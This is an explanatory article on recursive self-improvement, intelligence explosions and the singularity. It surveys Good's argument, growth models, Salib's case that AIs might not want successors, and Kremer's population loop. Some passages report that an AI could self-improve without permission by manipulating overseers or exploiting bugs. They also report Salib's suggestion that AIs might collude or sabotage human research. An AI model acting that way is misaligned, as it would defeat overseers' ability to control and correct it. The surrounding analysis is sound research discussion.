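# Recursive Self-Improvement and the Singularity: Whether an Intelligence Explosion Needs It, and When Its Returns Diminish

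## What are recursive self-improvement, an intelligence explosion and a singularity?

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system improves itself or its successors in ways that increase the ability to make further improvements. Some researchers think such a loop could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The explosion might lead to a technological singularity, the hypothesised point at which AI-driven change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. The three terms have different meanings, but writers often use them interchangeably, and people who argue about whether "it" will happen frequently have different things in mind.

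### Good's argument

The classic statement of the idea is a short passage in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later quotations tend to omit.

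The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge kept that condition when he quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He also included Good's forecast that such a machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, which turned out to be wrong. Good's guess about the machinery has proved more accurate. He expected the first one to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

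The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explained why a machine that designs better machines than people do should also be able to design one better than itself. A machine smarter than any human can design something smarter than the smartest machine humans could design. Since humans designed this machine, it can design something smarter than itself. The same reasoning then applies to its successor, and so on. Chalmers assumed that intelligence can be compared across systems and that each machine actually does what it is capable of, though a war, a ban or a lack of interest could prevent it from doing so.

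Even if all of that holds, the argument implies only that machines would keep getting smarter, not how quickly. If each machine's improvement on its maker is half the size of the improvement before it, every machine is smarter than the last, as Good wanted, but the total gain never exceeds twice the first. An explosion needs gains that don't shrink this way, and Good's passage gives no reason to expect them.

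### The loop, the explosion and the singularity

Good described machines designing other machines, which is broader than one program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly describes how the self-improvement loop in present-day AI can run through a system of AI agents, human researchers, automatic tests and computers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also models an entire research operation, with a delay between a gain in AI ability and the faster research that results. The generation time is how long one trip around the loop takes.

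Under a test from *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), self-improvement is recursive if a change that the system keeps also alters how the next improvement comes about. An AI agent that writes itself better notes on booking flights fails the test, because it has improved only at booking flights. An AI system that finds a way to train neural networks with less money or time passes, provided the savings go into building a better AI researcher.

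Self-modification is a weaker notion, in which a system changes its own code, weights or surrounding software, whether or not this makes it better at improving. Some computer viruses constantly rewrite themselves without getting better at anything. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use that example for the lowest of three levels they take from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. At the second level, a system gets better at its tasks by a fixed method, with diminishing returns. At the third, it gets better at improving itself, and they judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached this level. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, draw a similar distinction after surveying 1,250 papers. Nearly all of that research concerns systems that improve against a fixed external standard, and very little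 concerns systems that also change the standard or the process of improvement.

Sources differ on how much of the work an AI must do for the process to count as "recursive self-improvement". *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, also includes cases where humans still do almost everything and loops that quickly fizzle out. The broader usage fits the definition at the top of this section, since a loop can include people.

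The choice of definition affects how to read forecasts. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, published in Der Spiegel, Schlak (2026) reports that the computer scientist Jeff Clune puts the chance of a self-improving AI at around 10% within two years and 50% within five. Clune isn't a neutral party, since his startup has raised more than $650 million to build one. His odds only make sense for something close to Anthropic's strict definition, because small examples of self-improvement in the broad sense already exist, such as AI systems that speed up parts of the code used to train AI.

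Zhang and colleagues describe recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process, and the singularity as the supposed end state. This is a good way to remember the terms, but one stage doesn't guarantee the next. Self-improvement can continue for a while and then stall. Progress can also accelerate dramatically without being self-reinforcing. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives an example in which AI makes research ten times faster but never speeds it up any further. A decade's worth of progress would then arrive every year, which is fast enough to count as an explosion, but the curve would keep the same basic shape, compressed into a tenth of the time.

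"Singularity" has the least settled meaning of the three terms. In the 1950s the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann speaking of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, which he described as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Chalmers later distinguished a loose sense (ever faster change with unpredictable consequences), a moderate sense (Good's intelligence explosion, whatever its speed) and a strict sense in which speed and intelligence go to infinity.

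The strict sense of "singularity" comes from mathematics. A growth equation has a finite-time singularity when the quantity it describes passes every finite level before some fixed date. The standard example goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose AI systems design the chips they run on, and the first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. By contrast, exponential growth, however fast, stays finite at every date. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), notes that people now say "Singularity" for any rapid AI take-off, including ones whose equations contain no singularity.

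Physical limits would stop Solomonoff's chips well short of infinity, and hardly anybody who works with these equations seems to expect otherwise. They use the equations to describe part of the growth, and expect them to fail before the date when they reach infinity.

### What a loop could improve

Where a self-improvement loop might run depends on how developers build current AI systems. Most leading systems centre on a large language model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on a huge collection of adjustable numbers called weights.

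In pretraining, the developer repeatedly adjusts the network's weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous amount of text. AI could improve this process by finding a better network design, picking better data or reducing the computation needed, so that the next model arrives sooner or is more capable. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* estimates that each cycle of this loop takes months.

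Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming jobs, a checker scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. An AI system could write new tasks, build better checkers or improve the training method. A round can take days to months, depending on its size. The checker is a weak point, because a model that trains against a bad one gets better at the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement, where "better" always means better according to some evaluator.

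The scaffold, sometimes called a "harness", is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A model becomes an agent when its scaffold lets it act, look at the result and act again. Because the scaffold is text and code, the agent can edit it directly, and a round of editing can take seconds.

All of this runs on specialised chips in data centres. AI could design better chips for existing factories, which has usually taken a year or more per generation, or it could improve the factories themselves. Improving the factories is by far the slowest loop. The machines that print the finest circuits use extreme ultraviolet light, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says that designing a successor to them takes decades.

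The fastest self-improvement loop also changes the least. An agent that rewrites its scaffold every few seconds still runs on the same model, and the essay expects such an agent to run out of useful changes quickly. Larger gains need new weights, and beyond that new hardware, which take longer. AI would also have to replace the people who make models, whose work Anthropic divides into engineering (writing code and running the training) and research (deciding which experiments to try and interpreting the results). A system that excels at engineering may still have to wait for someone to do the research.

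All of these parts were already growing before AI began to contribute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. The product is about 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. This baseline growth is already exponential and comes mostly from human effort, so an intelligence explosion has to be faster than that.

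The difference between growing exponentially and growing faster than that is easy to underrate. Here are three quantities that all start at 1.

| Step | Linear (add 1 each time) | Exponential (double each time) | Faster than exponential (multiply by 2, then 3, then 4, and so on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 5,040 |
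| 8 | 9 | 256 | 362,880 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 39,916,800 |

The columns are identical after one step, and after two they are still close enough for a noisy measurement to confuse them. By the tenth step, the right-hand column is about 39,000 times the middle one. It is still finite, though, and if every step takes a year, it will be finite every year. Growth can therefore be faster than any exponential without producing a finite-time singularity. Solomonoff's chips produced one because each step took half as long as the one before.

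Which column AI belongs in depends partly on how its intelligence is measured. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, on which the same programs have improved exponentially. There is no agreed measure of general intelligence, so a claim that AI is growing "exponentially" means little unless we know which quantity is growing.

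### Three claims that need separate evidence

People discussing self-improving AI often conflate three claims: that AI speeds up AI research, that the speed-up sustains itself, and that it ends in a singularity.

To speed up AI research, AI only has to help researchers get more done than they would without it. People can try to measure whether it does so today. Anthropic, for instance, reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

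For the speed-up to sustain itself, each round must bring large enough gains to keep the next rounds coming faster, even as the easy improvements run out. The amount of code AI writes can't establish this, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against inferring a sustained process from growing AI participation. AI could do most of the development work without a self-sustaining speed-up. In one future Anthropic sketches, people still choose the directions and judge the results, and the overall pace depends on whatever hasn't sped up. The company has already seen a mild case of this, when human code review became a bottleneck after AI began producing more code.

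A singularity requires more than an intelligence explosion, because the acceleration has to continue until change is too fast for anyone to foresee or, in the strict mathematical sense, without any limit. Genewein and colleagues call sustained growth of the strict kind a strong assumption, since friction in real systems typically slows it into an S-shaped curve long before the date when it would become infinite. They add that nobody knows where this slowdown would begin for automated AI research. It could happen just above today's level or many orders of magnitude higher.

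## How does improving oneself differ from being superintelligent?

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, however it became that capable and whatever it does next. Self-improvement is a process, and even a very weak system can carry it out. In principle, then, a system can be superintelligent, self-improving, both or neither.

| | Does not improve itself | Improves itself |
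|---|---|---|
| Not superintelligent | A chess engine | A small program that rewrites its own code |
| Superintelligent | A static superintelligence | The machine in Good's argument |

A top chess engine beats every human alive, and its code stays the same until its developers release a new version. Within chess, that makes it a good model of a static superintelligence. But it is still a narrow system that can't do anything else, including write a better chess engine, which is why it never redesigns itself. A system that was superhuman at everything could probably redesign itself, so if it didn't, there would have to be some other reason.

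A weak self-improver might be a program that tries random changes to its own settings and keeps any that make it run faster. It can improve itself but is bad at everything else. Real self-improving programs are more sophisticated (one called STOP edits the code it uses to improve code), but they are still far from superintelligent.

Both systems in the bottom row are hypothetical. A static superintelligence neither changes its own design nor builds successors. For example, a company might train one, freeze its weights and use it for medical research. It could keep making discoveries while its design stayed the same. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Peter Salib (2024) accepts that people could create a superintelligence without help from self-improving AI, for instance by running millions of human-level AI systems that coordinate well enough to act as a superintelligence together.

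A system's place on the grid can also change over time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", used "seed AI" for a system that would start the loop and grow from there. Zhang and colleagues report that his definition requires the self-improvement to expand the system's capacity to improve. A seed AI could therefore begin well below human level at most things and become superintelligent later, if its loop keeps working.

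### Which changes are recursive?

Yudkowsky's condition is easy to state and surprisingly hard to check, because AI systems can change themselves in many ways. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, sort these changes with a simple formula:

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ, Φₖ)

Here X is the thing that changes, k is the version number, and Φ is the feedback about what worked. I is the "improver", which proposes, tests, selects and applies changes. An ordinary improvement process runs the same I repeatedly on a changing X. The process becomes recursive when the improver also changes and the new improver carries out the next round.

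The table applies this to five kinds of change.

| What changes | Example | Does it outlast the task? | Is it recursive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An output | A model corrects its own draft | No | No |
| The scaffold | An agent writes itself a new debugging tool | Yes | Only if the tool helps it make later improvements |
| The weights | A model trains on its own correct solutions | Yes | Only if the retrained model is better at making improvements |
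| A successor | An AI system designs and trains a new model | Yes | Only if the new model is better at the next round of design |
| The method of improvement | An AI research system changes how it chooses experiments | Yes | Yes, if later rounds use the new method and it works better |

Liu and colleagues add another target, the environment, meaning the tasks and conditions an agent learns from. An AI system that writes itself harder practice problems is changing its environment. They also sort systems by whether feedback comes from people, the results of actions, other AI systems, or evaluation methods that change over time. The target and the source of feedback are separate questions, so a system could revise its own improver while people still judge the results.

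The rows of the table overlap in practice. In many systems a language model proposes the changes, so the model is part of the improver, and new weights change the improver whether or not anyone planned it. A system can also produce better agents without changing the improver. AIDE² went through a series of better and better AI research agents, while the outer program that rewrote them stayed the same for the whole main run.

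To test whether an improver has become better at improving, researchers can give the old and new versions the same starting system and the same budget, and see which gets further. Liu and colleagues describe two such comparisons. In a system called MetaRSI-v1, an updated improver gained 7.2 points in the second round, against 4.9 without the update. After five rounds the totals were 26.2 and 20.7, but the gains per round were shrinking for both. In the other comparison, a research agent discovered by AIDE² finished at about 0.780 and the original outer program at about 0.782, which is effectively no difference given three runs each. The MetaRSI-v1 result is decent evidence of recursion in one setting, but it also shows that the gains from a recursive loop can diminish.

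### What a superintelligence would need before a loop could start

Suppose a static superintelligence exists. Five things would have to be in place before it could begin improving itself.

A superintelligent system would need access to its own design to improve itself. Very intelligent people can't redesign their brains, partly because they have no usable description of them. Zhang and colleagues argue that a system capable of complete self-modification must be able to recover an adequate description of its own structure, though not necessarily a copy of every weight. They find no evidence that current language models can do this. Lacking such a description is less of an obstacle to building a successor, because the developer keeps the training code and data in ordinary files, which a system with access could study as an engineer would.

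Computing power is a separate hurdle. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026), as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train as large a language model from scratch as its environment allowed. The system did the whole job from one short instruction. When he asked it to improve the new model, it tried and evaluated all kinds of changes, apparently with some success. The new model was still far less capable than the system that made it, which didn't surprise him, given how small it had to be. The system could carry out the steps, but it had a tiny fraction of the hardware used to train it. Conitzer adds that a key algorithmic improvement might make up for some of that shortfall.

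The system would also need permission, or a way to act without it. An owner could forbid the work, but *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) lists indirect ways to do it anyway, such as manipulating the person in charge, influencing how a future AI turns out, or exploiting the system's own bugs. Requiring permission might not be much of a barrier either. Conitzer worries that people would lose track of what the process was doing and let it continue because the AI argued that it was safe. He compares them to judges who find it hard to go against an opaque "high-risk" label for a defendant.

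A system can improve itself only if there are improvements left to find. Even a superintelligent system would gain little from another redesign if it were already close to the best its hardware can support.

Finally, the system needs a reason to improve itself. The usual view is that almost any goal would provide one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists self-improvement among the "instrumental goals", which are useful for achieving nearly any other goal. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same argument. It says that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because becoming smarter can probably get you more of whatever you want.

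### Would an AI want a smarter successor?

Salib, who is a law professor, thinks this reasoning overlooks something. If people have good reason to fear building an AI smarter than themselves, then that AI has much the same reason to fear building one smarter than itself. (He uses words like "fear" and "want" as shorthand. His argument only needs a goal-directed AI that behaves as if it had such feelings.)

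The trouble is alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its maker intends. Salib's running example is an AI that makes paper clips and is considering building a more capable successor. Copying its goal to the successor may not align the two. If training rewarded the successor only for the clips it made itself, it would learn to care only about its own clips, and the older AI would have created a stronger competitor.

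Training both machines on the same reward might not give them the same goal, because AI systems often learn goals that differ from the reward they trained on. In one experiment that Salib cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. They then moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, and it kept collecting every key it could find. The paper-clip machine might similarly have learned the goal of bending metal. Its successor, trained on the same reward, might discover that casting clips is more efficient and learn the goal of casting instead. That successor would make more clips but still be a disaster for the older machine's goal. To avoid this, the older machine would first have to work out its own goals from billions of weights, and understanding a neural network that well is also one of the main obstacles for human researchers.

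*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as a general problem of building successors and compares it to royal succession. Things can go wrong even if the heir isn't malicious, because the builder may not fully understand its own goals.

Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving AI, recognising the danger, and aligning what it builds. He considers all six possible orders and thinks the most likely is that AI first recognises the danger, then becomes able to improve itself, and solves alignment last. He notes that most people can follow the argument for why smarter AI might be dangerous, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. He also expects that anyone searching for a way to build a capable, aligned AI will first find many ways to build capable, unaligned ones.

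Salib therefore predicts that when AI reaches roughly human level, progress will plateau until someone solves alignment, "at least if AIs have their way". An AI that solved alignment before it could do AI research would have no reason to pause. This should be less dangerous than it sounds, because it is likely only if alignment is easier than AI research. People can already do AI research, so in that case they should be able to solve alignment soon too. Salib calls self-improvement only "somewhat unlikely", but *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* makes a similar case and concludes that a fast take-off by a misaligned AI is impossible unless that AI can solve alignment.

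One way to resist the argument is to look for improvements that leave an AI's goals alone. Faster chips, more memory and better tools all seem fairly safe, and enough of them might make an AI clever enough to solve alignment. Salib concedes that better hardware is relatively low-risk, but he thinks a large gain in speed alone could change an AI's priorities. A commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues that an AI also has a runnable copy of itself and of the process that created it, so it can experiment with small changes to a recipe that already produces something like itself. People building AI have never had that starting point. If the commenter is right, Salib's comparison between humans and AIs fails on a point his argument depends on.

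*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accepted by the journal *Philosophical Studies*, argues that choosing good means to your ends doesn't require you to preserve those ends. If so, a rational AI could accept a successor with different goals, though it might still object to being destroyed. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* concludes that when an agent optimises imperfectly, modifying itself can make its alignment deteriorate exponentially. This gives an AI another reason to be careful, but it also suggests that an agent could badly damage its goals by accident.

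Competition might still push an AI to improve itself, since it might reason, as companies do, that a rival's AI will go ahead even if it refuses. Salib replies that AIs might cooperate better than people, because they could show each other their code and there might be only a few of them at first. He also suggests that they might sabotage human research to stop anyone else from building something dangerous. One commenter recalls a tabletop exercise in which the misaligned AIs refused to start an intelligence explosion because they didn't expect to control the result. But people play the AIs in these exercises, so this mostly shows that the argument appeals to people.

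The biggest problem for Salib's prediction is that developers can override an AI's refusal. Even Manheim, who wants AIs to refuse, admits in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* that a company can retrain a system until it complies. Salib first posted his paper in May 2023, when AI wasn't much good at AI research. AI systems now do a good deal of this work, and they do it when told to. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes Anthropic's claim in May that Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code. Salib could fairly answer that these systems aren't yet the fully human-level agents he had in mind, and that they have little choice about the work they do. Still, there is little sign so far of the reluctance he predicted.

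### Who or what is the "self"?

Salib assumes an AI that has something to lose when its successor arrives. Manheim goes further and says that today's models aren't improving themselves at all, because "they are just creating future replacements" and the company will discard each model as soon as it has something better. Genewein and colleagues use "self" only in a structural sense, to mean that the process feeds back into itself, and suggest that "recursive auto-improvement" would do just as well. Their account also covers improvement through data and through groups of AI agents that divide up work and specialise. Such a group could get better at AI research without any member redesigning itself.

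Differences over what the term means have caused practical trouble. In October 2026 Conitzer attended an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where his working group tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to proceed with recursive self-improvement. Suggestions ranged from reducing cybersecurity vulnerabilities to ensuring that the resulting AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. The group soon realised that it had to be clearer about what it was discussing. It was unclear whether the term covered cases where people still do some of the steps while AI greatly speeds up the rest, which Conitzer thinks is already happening, or cases where AI does everything except that people supply the hardware or approve each step. He came to think that the members differed even more over what would happen afterwards, especially whether people would still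 be able to understand it.

Salvaggio, a sceptic, argues that a self-improvement loop needs something to produce a signal showing which changes are improvements. He describes a test in which researchers gave AI agents the research questions from unpublished human papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at using feedback and recognising when an approach had failed. If the "self" is the AI alone, then on this evidence it lacked a part of the loop that human researchers supply, but a whole company, with its staff, agents and data centres, has every part.

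If the "self" in self-improvement includes a whole company or industry, recursive self-improvement has been happening for decades, because engineers have long used computers to design better computers. Anthropic's strict definition includes only the AI, which rules out a laboratory where AI does all the research and one person clicks "approve", even though that laboratory might progress almost as fast as a fully automated one. It seems more useful to state what the "self" includes and then ask how much of the next improvement comes from the AI within it.

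The boundary also determines whose wishes count. A company has many reasons to want a better model and doesn't share the current model's reasons to avoid one, so it could build one even if Salib is entirely right about what an AI would want.

### How static could a superintelligence be?

The difference between a level of ability and a process is clearest for narrow systems like the chess engine, whose superhuman skill has nothing to do with building AI. The difference becomes less clear as systems become more general. By Good's reasoning, a system better than people at everything would also be better at designing AI. The definition of superintelligence covers only "nearly all" tasks, so AI research could conceivably be an exception. That would be odd, though, because AI research draws on programming, mathematics and experimental judgement, and a superintelligence would be superhuman at most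 or all of these.

A superintelligence would therefore almost certainly have the skill to improve AI. It might still not improve itself, because its owner withholds the necessary files or chips, because there is nothing left to improve, or because Salib is right that it would prefer not to. Some of these conditions could change quickly. A superintelligence might start designing AI if someone gave it more hardware, whereas a chess engine would not.

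People could also get around the restriction without modifying the system. If an engineer asks a static superintelligence how to train a better model and follows its advice, the engineer has built a successor without the superintelligence altering its own design. The engineer could then ask the successor the same question and repeat the process. To prevent this loop, the owner would have to control what people ask the system and what they do with its answers, as well as what it does to its own code.

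## Could there be a singularity without self-improvement?

The usual case for saying that a singularity requires self-improving AI is an argument about who does the research. In outline, it runs:

1. Whoever does AI research sets the pace of AI progress.
2. If humans do all of it, their number and the speed at which they think limit the pace.
3. Runaway progress would have to break through that limit.
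4. So progress can run away only if AI does much of the research that produces better AI.

Much of this argument is true, but every step has a gap. Even if every step holds, the conclusion is weaker than it looks, because an AI could do AI research without ever getting better at it.

### Are human researchers the limit?

Researchers clearly affect the pace of AI progress. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) suggest imagining that there were only a tenth as many human researchers today, or that they worked at a tenth of the speed. Progress would probably slow dramatically.

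AI progress would continue even if every AI researcher stopped looking for better algorithms tomorrow. Cheaper chips and higher spending would still multiply effective compute by almost four each year, according to estimates by Genewein and colleagues. People could therefore advance AI a long way with money and hardware alone, perhaps as far as superintelligence.

But spending can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long, because at that rate it rises tenfold every two and a half years. Chan and colleagues report that AI companies already deploy more capital, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined. Once spending levels off, any further growth has to come from research on algorithms and chips. So the claim that research sets the pace is weak for the next few years and much stronger after that.

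The supply of researchers also limits human research. According to Chan and colleagues, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold. They think that if AI research were fully automated, the AI workforce could grow by the same factor in months or years, even if efficiency improved no faster than it does now. Better tools raise the limit on human research by letting each person get more done, but it has risen slowly.

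### A tenfold speed-up

Even if people are too few and too slow, and AI has to do much of the work, progress could become extremely fast without each advance speeding up the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord gives the example of a one-off tenfold speed-up, which brings a decade of progress every year.

If progress were ten times as fast, algorithms that would have become three times as efficient in a year would instead become 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as efficient. On a logarithmic chart, this growth is still a straight line, but ten times steeper. Ord is mainly interested in growth that keeps accelerating, but he thinks a fixed speed-up would bring many of the same dangers.

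It's less clear that a real speed-up in research would stay free of self-improvement. Suppose a company built an AI that made research ten times faster and used it to create better AI. Self-improvement wouldn't follow if the company kept the better AI away from research, which would take unusual restraint, or if the better AI didn't speed research up any further. The second could happen if progress were limited by something other than research ability, such as the time experiments take to run. In most other cases, the company would use the better AI to build the next one and a loop would begin, though it might not last.

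### Vinge's four paths

Vinge didn't think that superhuman intelligence had to come from AI at all. In 1993 he listed four ways to reach it:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that "wake up" along with their users
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman
- biological improvements to the human brain

None of these requires an AI that redesigns itself. Vinge thought that linking people with computers, which he called intelligence amplification, was probably much easier than building pure AI, because the human brain already exists. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

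Some of these paths contain their own feedback loops. A person with a brain implant could use it to design a better implant, which would be self-improvement by a human. The three paths that don't involve biology depend largely on better hardware, and engineers have long used computers to design better computers. This loop improves the engineers' tools without changing the design of any AI.

Vinge described how the hardware loop might fail. If matching the brain took vastly more computing power than most people expected, engineers might not manage to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design, and performance would level off. The world would have some very powerful machines and a golden age, but also "an end of progress". So in Vinge's account, human-led hardware growth can lead to a singularity without automated design only if superhuman intelligence is fairly close.

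He was less clear about what happens once superhuman intelligence arrives. He called both superhuman intelligence and an "intellectual runaway" the essence of the Singularity. He expected the first to lead to the second, because he saw no reason why superhuman minds wouldn't create still more intelligent ones. A static superintelligence would be superhuman without any runaway.

### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

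In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) believes that the acceleration began long before computers. Evolution and, later, technology use the products of each stage to make the next. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also invest more in it, which adds a second feedback loop. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limit, and a different method takes over. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years at first, every two years by the 1950s, and every year by the time he wrote.

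No machine redesigned itself to produce this history, but it is doubtful that the acceleration Kurzweil describes amounts to a singularity, because it is gradual. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles about every decade, so progress takes about 33 years to become ten times faster. In Ord's example, the same speed-up happens all at once.

Kurzweil also says that unenhanced humans clearly couldn't keep up with progress that accelerates indefinitely. His account then relies on scientists with mostly nonbiological brains who invent ways to become even more intelligent. Self-improvement therefore enters his account at the point where he begins to speak of the Singularity, though it is a merger of humans and machines that improves itself. Even then, he expects growth rates to stay finite.

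The law can't prove that the Singularity is inevitable, although *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) points out that Kurzweil treats it as proof. It describes a trend in past inventions that continues only if a new method turns up each time an old one runs out, and nobody can guarantee the next one. The law is also doubtful because "the rate of progress" has no agreed unit, so the trend depends heavily on which inventions one counts. The figures for computing are far more solid than the claim about technology in general.

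### Kremer's population loop

The best historical example of runaway growth without self-improvement is the loop between population and technology that Kremer (1993) models in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use each idea, so a larger population improves technology faster. Better technology then feeds more people.

Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Write A for the level of technology, p for population and g for the inventiveness of one person. Then:

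growth rate of A = g × p

On a fixed amount of land, each extra worker adds less than the one before. Population therefore rises until income per person falls back to the level at which population stops growing. In the simplest version of the model this happens instantly, which ties population to technology:

growth rate of p = g × p / (1 − α)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1, and it is higher when extra workers on the same land add more to output. Since g and α don't change, the growth rate of the population is proportional to its size. A population twice as large has twice the growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the previous one. As with Solomonoff's chips, this produces a finite-time singularity, even though nobody in the model becomes more intelligent.

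The long-run data fit the equation surprisingly well. World population grew by about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, by about 0.07% a year from then until 1600, and by 2% a year in the 1960s. If the growth rate had kept rising in proportion to population, population would have become infinite about fifty years later, early in this century. Instead, growth slowed as people became richer and had fewer children, a change called the demographic transition. Extra output no longer led to extra people.

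Kremer also found something close to a natural experiment. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off several parts of the world from one another. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have developed more advanced technology, and by about 1500 they had.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
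| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

Kremer ranks the technology of the four regions in the same order as their land area, which would happen by chance only one time in 24. That is suggestive, but the sample is very small, and the regions differed in many ways besides size. Estimates of ancient population are also rough. Holden Karnofsky, in *The Duplicator*, says researchers still disagree about whether the long history of the world economy follows an accelerating pattern. These doubts don't affect the mathematical point that a loop can accelerate by adding minds without improving them.

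### Copying an unchanged AI

Karnofsky argues that a machine that copies people would restart Kremer's loop. Children take years to raise and parents may not want more of them, but a copy would be an adult from the first day. Extra output could once again pay for extra people, whose ideas would raise output further.

In Karnofsky's example, a hundred people each produce one unit of resources, it takes ten units to make one more copy of a person, and the hundred people have five ideas a year, which together raise productivity by 5%. If the number of ideas rises in proportion to the population, there are about 300 people after nine years, 1,100 after fourteen, and 1.3 million after nineteen. The example generously assumes that ideas never get harder to find. Karnofsky acknowledges that in reality they might, in which case the population would have to grow faster than the difficulty does.

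An AI system is much easier to copy than a person. If AI reaches the level of expert researchers and costs about as much to run as today's systems, Chan and colleagues calculate that a single leading developer has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands. Even if the developer froze the system's design, it could put every copy to work on chips, factories and power plants. The copies would build more hardware, which would run more copies, which would build still more hardware. If the copies instead worked across the whole economy, the extra output could buy the hardware to run more of them. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes three feedback loops that a true AI worker could start, and only the first concerns AI algorithms.

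Better chips could reasonably count as self-improvement if the "self" includes the hardware the AI runs on. But Karnofsky's loop needs only more chips of the same kind, which add copies of the AI without improving it.

A more serious objection is that some problems need better minds, however many ordinary ones are available. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, observes that a standard model of AI research implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. That seems hard to believe. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more research work, which is like population growth, while greater capability widens the range of research tasks that AI can do at all. Vinge similarly doubted that a dog's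 mind running very fast for a thousand years would arrive at any human insight.

If Tadepalli and Vinge are right, copies of an unchanged AI would speed up the work it can already do and then get stuck on the rest. How soon they got stuck would depend on how capable the AI was when its owner froze the design. Copies of a chess engine would make no progress toward a singularity, but copies of a system that could do everything a good research team does might make a great deal. Kremer's loop took humans from stone tools to spaceflight with brains that his model treats as unchanging.

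In practice, copying and self-improvement are hard to separate. Many recent models of the intelligence explosion hold the AI's skill at human level and let only its efficiency grow, so that more copies can run on the same chips. Ord says this is really an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". The AI gets no smarter, but each change to its software speeds up the next, so the process still counts as recursive self-improvement.

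### Three meanings of "singularity"

Whether any of these routes leads to a singularity depends on what the word means. Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger version.

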